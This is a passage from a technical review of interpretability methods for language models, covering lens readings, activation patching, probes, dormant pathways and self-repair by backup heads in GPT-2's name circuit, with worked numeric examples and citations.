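| Added by late layers | 10 | 10 |
| Final logit | 11 | 14 |
| Final probability | 0.29 | 0.89 |

The whole difference between the two runs is present from the start, and the late layers process both runs the same way. On a graph scaled from 0 to 1, though, the early readings look the same and the curves separate only in the late layers.

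Plotting logits instead of probabilities would expose a difference of this kind, but it would not help if the early layers store the relevant information in a direction that the output map ignores. Suppose that direction holds a value *b* that records how strongly to avoid the word. If *b* is 3 in the succeeding run and 1 in the failing run, and a late layer subtracts 2*b* from the word's logit, the early lens readings are exactly equal, but the word's logit still ends up 4 lower in the succeeding run.

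The lens works poorly on early layers in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. At most layers, its average predictions were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's real ones. A probe may succeed where the lens fails, as *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) and *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) point out.

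Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, translates each layer's state before applying the output map:

TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*Ah* + *b*)

A tuned lens uses a separate matrix *A* and vector *b* for every layer, trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Using one on Qwen would largely address the concern that early layers store information in a different form, but it might still give a reading near zero for "Paris". In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that over 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens. A low reading from a tuned lens would be better evidence that the model hasn't yet started on the answer at that position, but it wouldn't show whether the model has already processed the instruction badly.

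Answering that question requires a probe for the instruction itself. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, trained such a probe on OLMo-2 models. It identified the instructed task from the state at the instruction's last token with over 98% accuracy. For forbidden words, the probe should learn to distinguish "do not use Paris" from "use Paris", because a probe that detects only the word may confuse the two. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, found that a vector computed for the instruction to avoid a word promoted that word. Subtracting a vector computed for the instruction to include the word worked better.

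If such a probe found a weaker prohibition in failing runs at an early layer, such as layer 10, the early layers might again be the source of the failure. A probe trained to predict failure directly would need a baseline, because it could just learn which prompts are hard. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that when system and user instructions conflicted, features of the prompt alone predicted with 80% balanced accuracy which one the model followed. Pressure is an obvious feature of this sort in Rana's data.

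### What the patches compare

Rana supported the lens readings with activation patching on 250 prompts, 50 from each pressure bin, with equal numbers of failures and successes. For each prompt, Rana ran the version with the instruction and replaced the residual stream after one layer, at the answer position only, with its value from the baseline version. The table gives the resulting change in the probability of the forbidden word, in percentage points. These figures come from a full rerun, because earlier patches had contaminated later ones in the first version of the study.

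| Layers patched | Change in failures | Change in successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | under 1 point either way | under 1 point either way |
| 18–19 | down 0 to 1 | up 1 to 3 |
| 20–23 | down 5 to 14 | up 1 to 6 |
| 24–25 | down 14 to 15 | up 2 to 7 |
| 26–27 | down 11 to 14 | up 24 to 38 |

Replacing only a layer's attention output had smaller effects, at most 10 points.

Every patch copies states from the baseline run to the instruction run of the same question, never from a success to a failure. The experiment therefore measures what the instruction changed at the answer position, separately in each group. Rana's claim that this is direct evidence that layers 20 to 27 carry the difference between compliance and violation seems too strong. A closer test would copy states between two runs of the same question in which the model obeys one wording of the instruction but not another.

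The result at layer 27 would have been the same whatever the model's mechanism. By that layer, everything that can still affect the output passes through the answer position, so patching it must reproduce the baseline probability exactly. The 38-point rise is just the average amount by which the instruction had lowered the word's probability in the successful runs that were patched.

The negative sign for failures also depends on the choice of prompts. The highest pressure bin accounts for 438 of the 624 failures, but only a fifth of those patched. In that bin, the word's average probability was 0.94 without the instruction and 0.86 with it, so patching layer 27 would raise the probability by about 8 points on average. The negative average comes from failures at lower pressures, where naming the word tends to make it more likely.

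On the lack of any effect in layers 0 to 17, Rana notes that later layers can still read the instruction from other positions. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) showed how much the position matters in three Llama models. One of their prompts lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asks for one of the two fields. In the earliest layers and up to a certain depth, copying the state at the word "fruit" into a run that asked for "glyph" often switched the answer, but beyond that depth it rarely did. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they also patched the last position before the answer, which had almost no effect until after that depth. An early patch at the answer position can therefore have no effect even while the early layers are processing the instruction at other positions.

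Patching one layer at a time can also miss interactions between layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that copying instruction states at two layers together often helped more than the two separate effects combined.

Some evidence also points away from the late layers. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, one by one. Layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the forbidden word, the strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17, and layers from 20 onward generally had smaller effects. Disabling a head also removes its indirect effects through later layers, which Rana's count of direct contributions leaves out. The models and prompts differ, so these results don't refute Rana's, but they make it risky to extend Rana's conclusion about late layers to other models.

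### Wrong readings in runs that end right

Even an accurate reading from a middle layer would not settle how a run ends. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, tested 17 models from three families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 278 pairs of short contexts. The two contexts in a pair differ only in something like a negation, which swaps the right answer. At each layer ℓ, Deng takes the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of the other, and compares this margin between the contexts:

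D(ℓ) = margin₁(ℓ) − margin₂(ℓ)

Subtracting the margin in context 2 from the margin in context 1 to get D cancels any general preference for one of the words. Suppose the first candidate is right in context 1 and the second in context 2. Margins of 1 and 2 at a middle layer give D = −1, which has the wrong sign. If the margins are 4 and −3 at the final layer, D is +7 and both answers are right.

The models got at least 97% of the pairs right, yet their middle layers often favoured the wrong answer. To check that this wasn't just an artifact of the lens, Deng copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt, and they pushed the model toward the wrong answer there too. The check was needed because the raw lens had exaggerated the effect about thirtyfold for Llama-3.

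Deng then reduced, in steps to zero, what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. At zero, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. Answers changed mostly on pairs where the middle layers had leaned furthest the wrong way. In the top third of pairs by this measure, 11.0% of answers changed, and in the bottom third, none did. On a second set of pairs, about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

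So the late layers correct some errors, but about nine in ten answers in the top third of the first set survived without them. Much of the correction evidently happens earlier, which fits Deng's finding that the readings typically settle on the final answer between about a third and two thirds of the way through the model.

An intermediate reading leaves the outcome open because later layers keep adding to it. If the final rescaling is held fixed,

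final margin = margin at layer ℓ + everything that later layers add

The lens measures only the first term. The second term depends on the full state at all positions, including information the lens doesn't measure. Two runs can both have a lens reading of −1 at layer 15 and end at +7 and −0.5, if later layers add 8 in one and 0.5 in the other.

Training can also change the intermediate readings without changing the answers. Deng fine-tuned two copies of a small Qwen model, penalizing one for leaning the wrong way in the middle layers. Both copies answered every held-out question correctly, but the wrong-way lean, measured by transplanting states, was 0.043 in the penalized copy and 0.360 in the other.

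Rana's successful runs follow a similar course. With the instruction in place, the forbidden word's probability rises until about layer 25 and then falls, so a researcher who read only up to that layer could mistake a successful run for a failed one. But *Overthinking the Truth* reports that the final layers make a model's answers worse when the prompt contains examples with wrong answers, so a correct reading at a middle layer doesn't guarantee a correct final answer.

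## A digit-extraction model whose decoded variables are not all used

A signal can be accurate in every run without affecting the answer. The small digit-adding network contained an unused copy of this kind by design. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) found much the same thing in transformers that learned their task from examples.

The task is to report one digit of a number written in another base. The model receives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, where 0 means the units digit. The right answer is

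floor(N / Bᴰ) mod B

where "floor" means rounding down and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. Suppose N is 725, B is 8 and D is 1. Then 725 / 8 is 90.625, which rounds down to 90, and 90 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. Written in base 8, 725 is 1325, and 2 is indeed the second digit from the right.

A model that followed the formula would need to compute Bᴰ, then N / Bᴰ, then the rounded quotient. Language tasks rarely come with such a list of intermediate results. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starting weights and tested them on pairs of number and base that were not in the training data. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy, and two made no mistakes.

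### What the probes read

The prompt gives N, B and D in that order, so the model has all the inputs by the token for D. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes to read the four quantities at each token and layer. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation between examples that a probe predicts, where 1 is perfect. For comparison, they also tried to predict each quantity with a linear formula from the raw values of N, B and D.

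| Quantity | Where probes read it best | R² | R² from raw N, B, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ | token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| floor(N / Bᴰ) | token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| the answer | output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

This looks like a calculation that finds the power first, then the quotient, then the answer. But probes could also read the intermediate quantities well from untrained control networks with the same architecture, in some cases nearly as well as after training. An untrained network has no method for solving the task, so being able to read a quotient from it can't be evidence of a method.

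### What the answer depends on

To find out what the models use, Darade and Thorat first blocked the output positions from attending to the token for D. Blocking this connection in all ten layers reduced accuracy to 32%. Blocking it only in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%. So the output positions need information from that token, and they mostly get it before layer 4.

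Blocking a connection doesn't reveal what it carries, so they used patching to find out. In a run that the model got right, they replaced what the output positions read from the token for D, at every layer, with what those positions would have read in a donor run. Each donor run differed from the original in only one of N, B and D. The table shows the test applied to the example above, where the original answer is 2.

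| Donor differs in | Donor's rounded quotient | Answer if the model uses the quotient | Answer the patching results imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 300 | 37 | 37 mod 8 = 5 | 2 |
| B = 9 | 80 | 80 mod 8 = 0 | 2 |
| D = 2 | 11 | 11 mod 8 = 3 | 3 |

The models always kept their original answer when the donor differed in N or B, but switched to the donor's answer 99.84% of the time when it differed in D. The output positions therefore use the token for D only to determine which digit to output. Bᴰ and both versions of the quotient can also be decoded at that token, but they all depend on B, and the quotients also depend on N, so a model that used them would have changed its answer with the other donors.

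The quotient could still reach the output from some other token. Darade and Thorat looked for such a route by removing attention connections that the models didn't need. About 20% of the candidate connections were enough for 93.4% accuracy. In this reduced network, N, B and D reach the output positions mostly by separate routes and are combined only there. How they are combined is unknown. The output positions may well compute the quotient themselves, so the models may still follow the formula. But the experiments show that the models don't get the answer from the quotient that a probe reads at the token for D.

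Darade and Thorat did not compare failing with succeeding runs, and with so few mistakes there would be little to compare. But a diagnosis could go wrong here as it did in the digit-adding network. If one of these models misread the tens digit of 725 on its way to the output positions, a probe at the token for D would still decode the correct quotient, 90, and someone reasoning by elimination would wrongly conclude that the error was in the final step, taking the remainder.

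### How probing came apart from use

Researchers had doubts about probes before this model existed, because a probe is itself trained and may learn part of a task that they credit to the model being probed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and training a probe to predict it. A probe can only memorize such labels. Hewitt and Liang called a probe selective if it did much better on the real task than on this control.

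Accuracy was a crude way to compare the real task with the control. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, recounts a result by Voita and Titov (2020) in which a probe scored 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control. Voita and Titov also measured how many bits it took to encode the labels with the probe's help. The real task took 85 kilobits and the control took 470, about 5.5 times as many.

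Controls like these help show that the information comes from the model and not from the probe, but they don't show whether the model needs it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2021) found that models can encode linguistic properties that don't help with the task the models were trained on.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model needs a property by removing that property from its internal state. They trained a linear probe to detect the property, deleted the direction the probe relied on, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property. They then measured how much the model's behaviour changed, and deleted the same number of random directions as a control. How accurately a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered for the task.

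In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) showed that interventions that rely on a probe can mislead when a model stores the same information twice. Suppose an internal state holds two copies of a value, (2, 2), and the model uses the first copy while the probe has learned to read the second. To test what the model would do if the value were 5, a researcher adjusts the state until the probe reads 5. The state becomes (2, 5), but the model's output doesn't change because the model still uses the 2. The test wrongly suggests that the model doesn't use the value.

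Their remedy is to hide a random part of the state from the probe at each training step, so the probe must learn to read every copy. A probe that weights both copies equally would change the state to (5, 5), and the model would respond.

BERT has this kind of redundancy. Tucker and colleagues split its internal vectors in half and estimated how much information each half carries about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The estimates were 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information) for the separate halves and only 2.7 for both together, so most of this information is present in both halves.

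They then tested BERT on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog [blank] tall". The blank should be "was" if the man saw only the girl, and "were" if he saw both. When they used ordinary word-depth probes to alter BERT's representation of the sentence structure, its choice of verb hardly changed. It changed much more when they used the new probes. The new probes also showed that some fine-tuned models used sentence structure, which the older method had not detected.

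The digit experiments are fairly safe from this problem because Darade and Thorat replaced everything the output positions read from the token for D, not just a direction a probe had found. Any second copy of the quotient at that token would have changed too.

### Equal on right and wrong trials

Behaviour may never have depended on a signal that is equally readable in right and wrong runs, a possibility that the list-counting study left open. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*, scanned people's brains while they sorted shapes into three categories. The category could be decoded from both the early visual areas, which are laid out like a map of the visual field, and the lateral occipital complex, a later visual region that responds to objects. The pattern in the object region carried more information about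 the category on correct trials than on incorrect ones, but the patterns in the early areas did not. They concluded that the brain reads out the pattern in the object region to perform the task, and not those in the early areas.

Someone applying the elimination argument to the early visual areas would conclude that early vision worked properly on the incorrect trials and that the mistakes arose later. We can't tell from the comparison alone which of the two readings is right.

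de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, raise this very doubt about the study. The early patterns might be a by-product with no role in recognizing shapes, or they might be the raw material from which later areas construct the patterns that do track performance. The primary visual cortex sends its output mainly to other visual areas and not to those likely to make the final decision, so a weak link with behaviour is what one would expect either way.

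More broadly, they complain that neuroscientists should ask what the rest of the brain can decode, but tend to ask what an experimenter can decode. For example, a computer can combine signals from the whole primary visual cortex, whereas the next stage samples only a small region at a time. They also mention a patient, AG, who has a large visual field deficit but qualitatively normal maps of the visual field in the scanner. An outside observer could use those maps to locate objects, but evidently AG can't.

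A signal that *does* vary with success isn't necessarily used either. Drowsiness, for example, could degrade both a brain pattern and the person's answers without the pattern affecting the answers. The result can also depend on which kind of behaviour researchers measure. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* reports a link between brain patterns and perceived similarity in one part of the object region but not in another, the reverse of what Williams and colleagues found for performance. This is probably because one study involved sorting very distinct categories and the other involved subtle differences in shape.

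### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

Intervening is the way out of this ambiguity, but a patch can also make an unused signal look used. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates this with a network that should output its input x. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = x, h₃ = 0

output = h₁ + 2h₃

The first unit carries the answer. The second holds a copy that doesn't affect the output. The third is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. The example uses a run with x = 3 and a donor run with x = 5.

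| Copied from the donor | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 3, 0) | 5 |
| h₂ | (3, 5, 0) | 3 |
| h₃ | (3, 3, 0) | 3 |
| h₂ and h₃ | (3, 5, 0) | 3 |
| only the sum h₂ + h₃ | (3, 4, 1) | 5 |

The last row shows a patch along a single direction, or one-dimensional subspace. The patch sets the sum of h₂ and h₃ to the donor's value, 5, and leaves their difference at 3. This raises each unit by 1 and activates h₃, which was 0. The output becomes 5, as it would if the patch had changed the real carrier of x, but h₁ still holds 3.

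Suppose a bad weight makes h₁ equal to 2 when x is 3, so the network wrongly outputs 2. The sum h₂ + h₃ is still 3, the correct value. Copying in the donor's sum of 5 changes the hidden units to (2, 4, 1) and the output to 4, so the sum appears to be in use. A researcher who concluded that the sum is both correct and used would place the fault after the hidden layer, but it is actually in the weight that produces h₁.

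*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that mention Mary and John together and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". The experiment used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. In the MLP of layer 8, patching along such a direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore cut the effect to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP had an effect of −8%, meaning the model became slightly more confident in the right name.

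For a direction trained on the residual stream, by contrast, the corresponding figures were 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%, so the effect persisted in both checks. The paper recommends patching at bottlenecks like this one, where no earlier component can bypass the patch.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Geiger was also an author of the 2023 paper. They argue that internal states naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction will often have a part that those weights ignore. They show that in the three-unit network even the correct direction, h₁, fails the test of removing that part. Patching h₁ from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 after the removal.

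This counterexample is weaker than it looks. The 1.8 comes from leaving the remaining direction at less than unit length. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to make the loss worse, but a direct calculation gives the full 5 again. The misleading direction, h₂ + h₃, then also gives 5, because with a single output only one direction affects the result, and both candidates reduce to it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one only 20%. So neither version of the removal test can tell them apart in this network. The comparison with the whole component can, because copying h₂ and h₃ together has no effect.

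Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about GPT-2, where the direction in the MLP reversed the model's preference between the two names in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, and it would be weak evidence for having found what controls the model's choice of name. Still, a shift of 46.7% is large enough to mislead someone who ranks components by their effects. Whether the word "illusion" is fair also makes little difference for diagnosis, which depends on the values that produced the answer in the failing run, and h₃ was 0 in that run.

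### Patched states unlike any natural state

Activating a dormant unit is one way that patching may put a model in a state it never enters by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric reason. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that nearly every shape has this problem, except a box aligned with the coordinates. All three common intervention methods they tested produced states measurably further from the natural ones than natural states are from each other.

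Some of this divergence is harmless, for example when it lies in directions that don't affect the output of later weights. A small circuit built to decide between class A and class B shows that divergence can also be harmful. Three units feed the decision, each active only when its input exceeds a threshold, and a positive total means class A. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, giving totals of 0.25 or 0.5, while natural class B inputs activate none. The third unit is inactive for natural inputs of both classes.

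Researchers often try to turn an input from one class into another by adding the average difference between the classes. When Grant and colleagues did this to two class B inputs, both came out as class A, with totals of 0.5 and 0.25, the same totals that real members of class A have. But the first total came entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the outputs would think the intervention had reproduced the circuit's normal way of recognizing class A. The same change can also have no visible effect in one context and cause a wrong answer in another.

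Adding a penalty when training the direction to patch reduces the divergence. The penalty pulls each patched state toward the average of the natural states that have the intended values. In a language model based on Llama, this brought patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. On an artificial task, directions that caused less divergence in training also tended to work better on new classes. The paper has no reliable way yet to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

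The digit model's central result is that donors with a different N or B changed nothing. Dormant pathways would hardly explain this, because they mostly make an unused signal look used. A lack of effect could instead come from redundant copies, which make a used signal look unused.

### Used variables as predictors of correctness

Another way to check that a variable matters is to test whether it predicts when the model will be right on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. For each task, they used patching to find variables the model relies on with familiar inputs. They then altered the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding typos or changing the language.

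Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable's value from the new input into several runs where the model is known to answer correctly. If the patched runs give the answer that the variable should lead to, the model is probably working as usual, and the method predicts that its answer to the new input is right. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counterfactual simulation scored highest on 8 of the 10 altered versions, and its average score was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods.

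In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price falls between two bounds. Replacing the dollar signs with lira signs lowers its accuracy from 96% to 91%.

| Method of predicting correctness | Dollar signs | Lira signs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the variables the model uses | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

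With familiar inputs, an ordinary probe does better than the causal method, but its score doesn't show that it will fail when the currency changes. Choosing variables that the model uses helps only a little here if a probe then reads them. Most of the gain comes from testing whether those variables still have their usual effect.

The advantage also depends on knowing how the model does the task. On a broad multiple-choice exam, where the questions share little except their format, counterfactual simulation did no better on familiar inputs than the model's own confidence.

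Huang and colleagues found some exceptions in the early layers, where certain variables strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it would be right. They think the model computes these variables easily, whether or not it answers correctly. Such a signal would count as unused by the reasoning of Williams and colleagues, but patching shows that the model depends on it.

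## The GPT-2 name circuit and components that patching misses

Some of the patches in the last section made an unused signal look used. Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake, because changing a component can have no effect even when the model relies on it, or would rely on it if another component failed. The best-documented cases come from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on the Mary and John task from that section.

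### The task and the heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measured the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

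The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all. By tracing the answer backward from the output, Wang and colleagues arrived at a circuit (a part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour) of 26 heads. The main types are:

- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before and record where.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
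- Name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name movers push against the name they attend to, which makes the model less confident.
- Backup name movers copy the name mainly when the name movers are missing.

This account predicts that the model will fail more often when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which mentions Mary a second time, raised the share of sentences in which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%.

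To remove a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the shop, Susan gave a drink to". Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, much less than they expected. When they searched again for heads that directly affect the output, they found others doing the same job and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

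### Why a backup head looks unimportant

Suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 2 only if the main head hasn't copied the name.

| Removed | Main head adds | Backup head adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| backup head | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| main head | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing only the backup head changes nothing, as if it had nothing to do with names. Removing only the main head, which supplied all 3, lowers the total by just 1. Removing both lowers it by 3, so the backup head's effect of 2 appears only when the main head is gone.

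Measuring the intact model more carefully may not reveal backup components. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can be identical to an irrelevant component in its activation, in the output's sensitivity to it, and in the effect of removing it alone.

The backups in GPT-2 small are only partly dormant. On Gong and colleagues' prompts, the eight backups together added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. When the name movers were removed, the backups added 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, so that the backups could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which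 is good evidence that the backups' response accounts for part of the repair.

Mueller describes a more general problem, overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. Testing what happens without each cause in turn then misses all of them. A backup is slightly different because it contributes mostly after the main cause is removed. The MLPs in GPT-2 small may be closer to overdetermination. In early tests, Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP except the first, but couldn't do it when they removed all the later MLPs together.

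### From the Hydra effect to noisy self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it.

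Removing a single attention layer while the model completed factual statements often caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Only the first of these changes resembles a backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains the other with a simple case. An early component adds *x* to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, leaving 0.3*x*. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. No component has taken over the early one's function, even though the model appears to have repaired 70% of the damage.

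Rushing and Nanda later removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text. They compared how much a head added directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit fell when they removed the head. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely between heads, and even between tokens for the same head. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

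The 70% repair that McGrath and colleagues report is an average for whole layers of one model on one kind of prompt. It doesn't give a general rule for late heads, and it would be a mistake to use it to correct the measured effect of a single head.

Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from other heads or MLPs. Before the output map, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this step enlarges what remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they consider the figure rough.

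### Removing a head and restoring it

Patching has the same difficulty as ablation, and its result also depends on the direction of the patch. Noising copies a value from a bad run into a good one, and denoising copies a value from a good run into a bad one. The small networks showed that the two estimate quantities that differ by the interaction between the component and the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much this matters in trained models. Their bad run on the name task used a sentence with three unrelated names, which lacked the information needed for the answer, rather than a sentence on which the model made a mistake.

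In the example with one main head and one backup, neither head finds "Mary" in such a sentence, and both add 0. Restoring the main head's contribution of 3 raises the logit difference from 0 to 3, but removing it from the original sentence lowers the difference only from 3 to 2. Head 9.9, a name mover in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, follows this pattern closely. Restoring it raises the logit difference by 2.575, and removing it lowers the difference by 0.294. Among the 144 heads, it ranks first by the effect of restoring and twelfth by the effect of removing. The four backups that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by restoring, and between 15th and 128th by removing.

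Restoring misses other heads. All nine heads that detect the repeated name, or help detect it, rank in the top 26 by the effect of removing them, but only one ranks that high by the effect of restoring it. Their signal helps only if a later head can find "Mary" and copy it, and the bad run contains no "Mary".

The table shows how well the two rankings of heads agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

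| Task | Model | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | one word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 small | a larger change | 0.513 |
| Names | GPT-2 medium | three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 XL | a larger change | 0.10 |

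The rankings agree only when the prompts are close. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched values of six heads from the good run toward the bad one, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. But distance can't be the only factor, because the same change of names gives 0.509 in one model and 0.15 in the next larger one.

Very similar prompts make the two rankings agree, but they can also hide important heads. When the names are swapped, none of the four induction heads is in the top 26 of the removal ranking, but one of them ranks second when the bad run has three unrelated names.

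An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why. They patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with values from other sentences. When the repeated name was in a different position in those sentences, the patch did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. When a different name was repeated in the same position, the figure was under 8%. These heads mainly encode the repeated name's position, which doesn't change when "Mary" and "John" are swapped.

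### Repair, or a standing opposition

The tests so far either keep a head or remove it entirely. Reducing its signal gradually can show whether a later component switches on when the signal is lost or was responding to it all along. The later component's output would stay flat and then jump if it switches on, but would change smoothly if it was already responding.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the standing response. They paired each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer and set the main component's signal to a chosen dose, λ. A dose of +1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on the partner prompt, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer, and fitted a line:

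contribution = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope γ a counterweight. It contributes more, or opposes less, as the main signal falls. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "own" averages about −1.79 and γ is −1.16, so its contribution is about −2.95 at the normal dose and −1.79 at dose 0. Removing the main signal raises the neuron's contribution by 1.16. Someone might call that rise repair, even though the neuron opposes the right answer at both doses.

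The main test asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, with out-of-sample R² from 0.65 to 0.91 across models.

Ahmad and colleagues then varied the two name movers in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, so they can respond to the change. Seven of them followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

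This is decent evidence against an all-or-nothing switch, and it fits the finding by Gong and colleagues that the backups respond more as more name movers disappear. The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues report that, in the tests on true and false statements, interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the results at held-out doses better than the line did.

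"Standing opposition" is also a misleading description of some counterweights. A head with an "own" value of 1 and a slope of −0.4 adds 0.6 normally and 1.0 at dose 0, so it supports the answer in both cases and adds more when the main signal weakens. The backups in GPT-2 small seem to include both kinds. Using noising, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the name movers changes head 11.2 from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (+0.24) and makes head 10.2, which was already slightly helpful, more so (+0.05 to +0.31).

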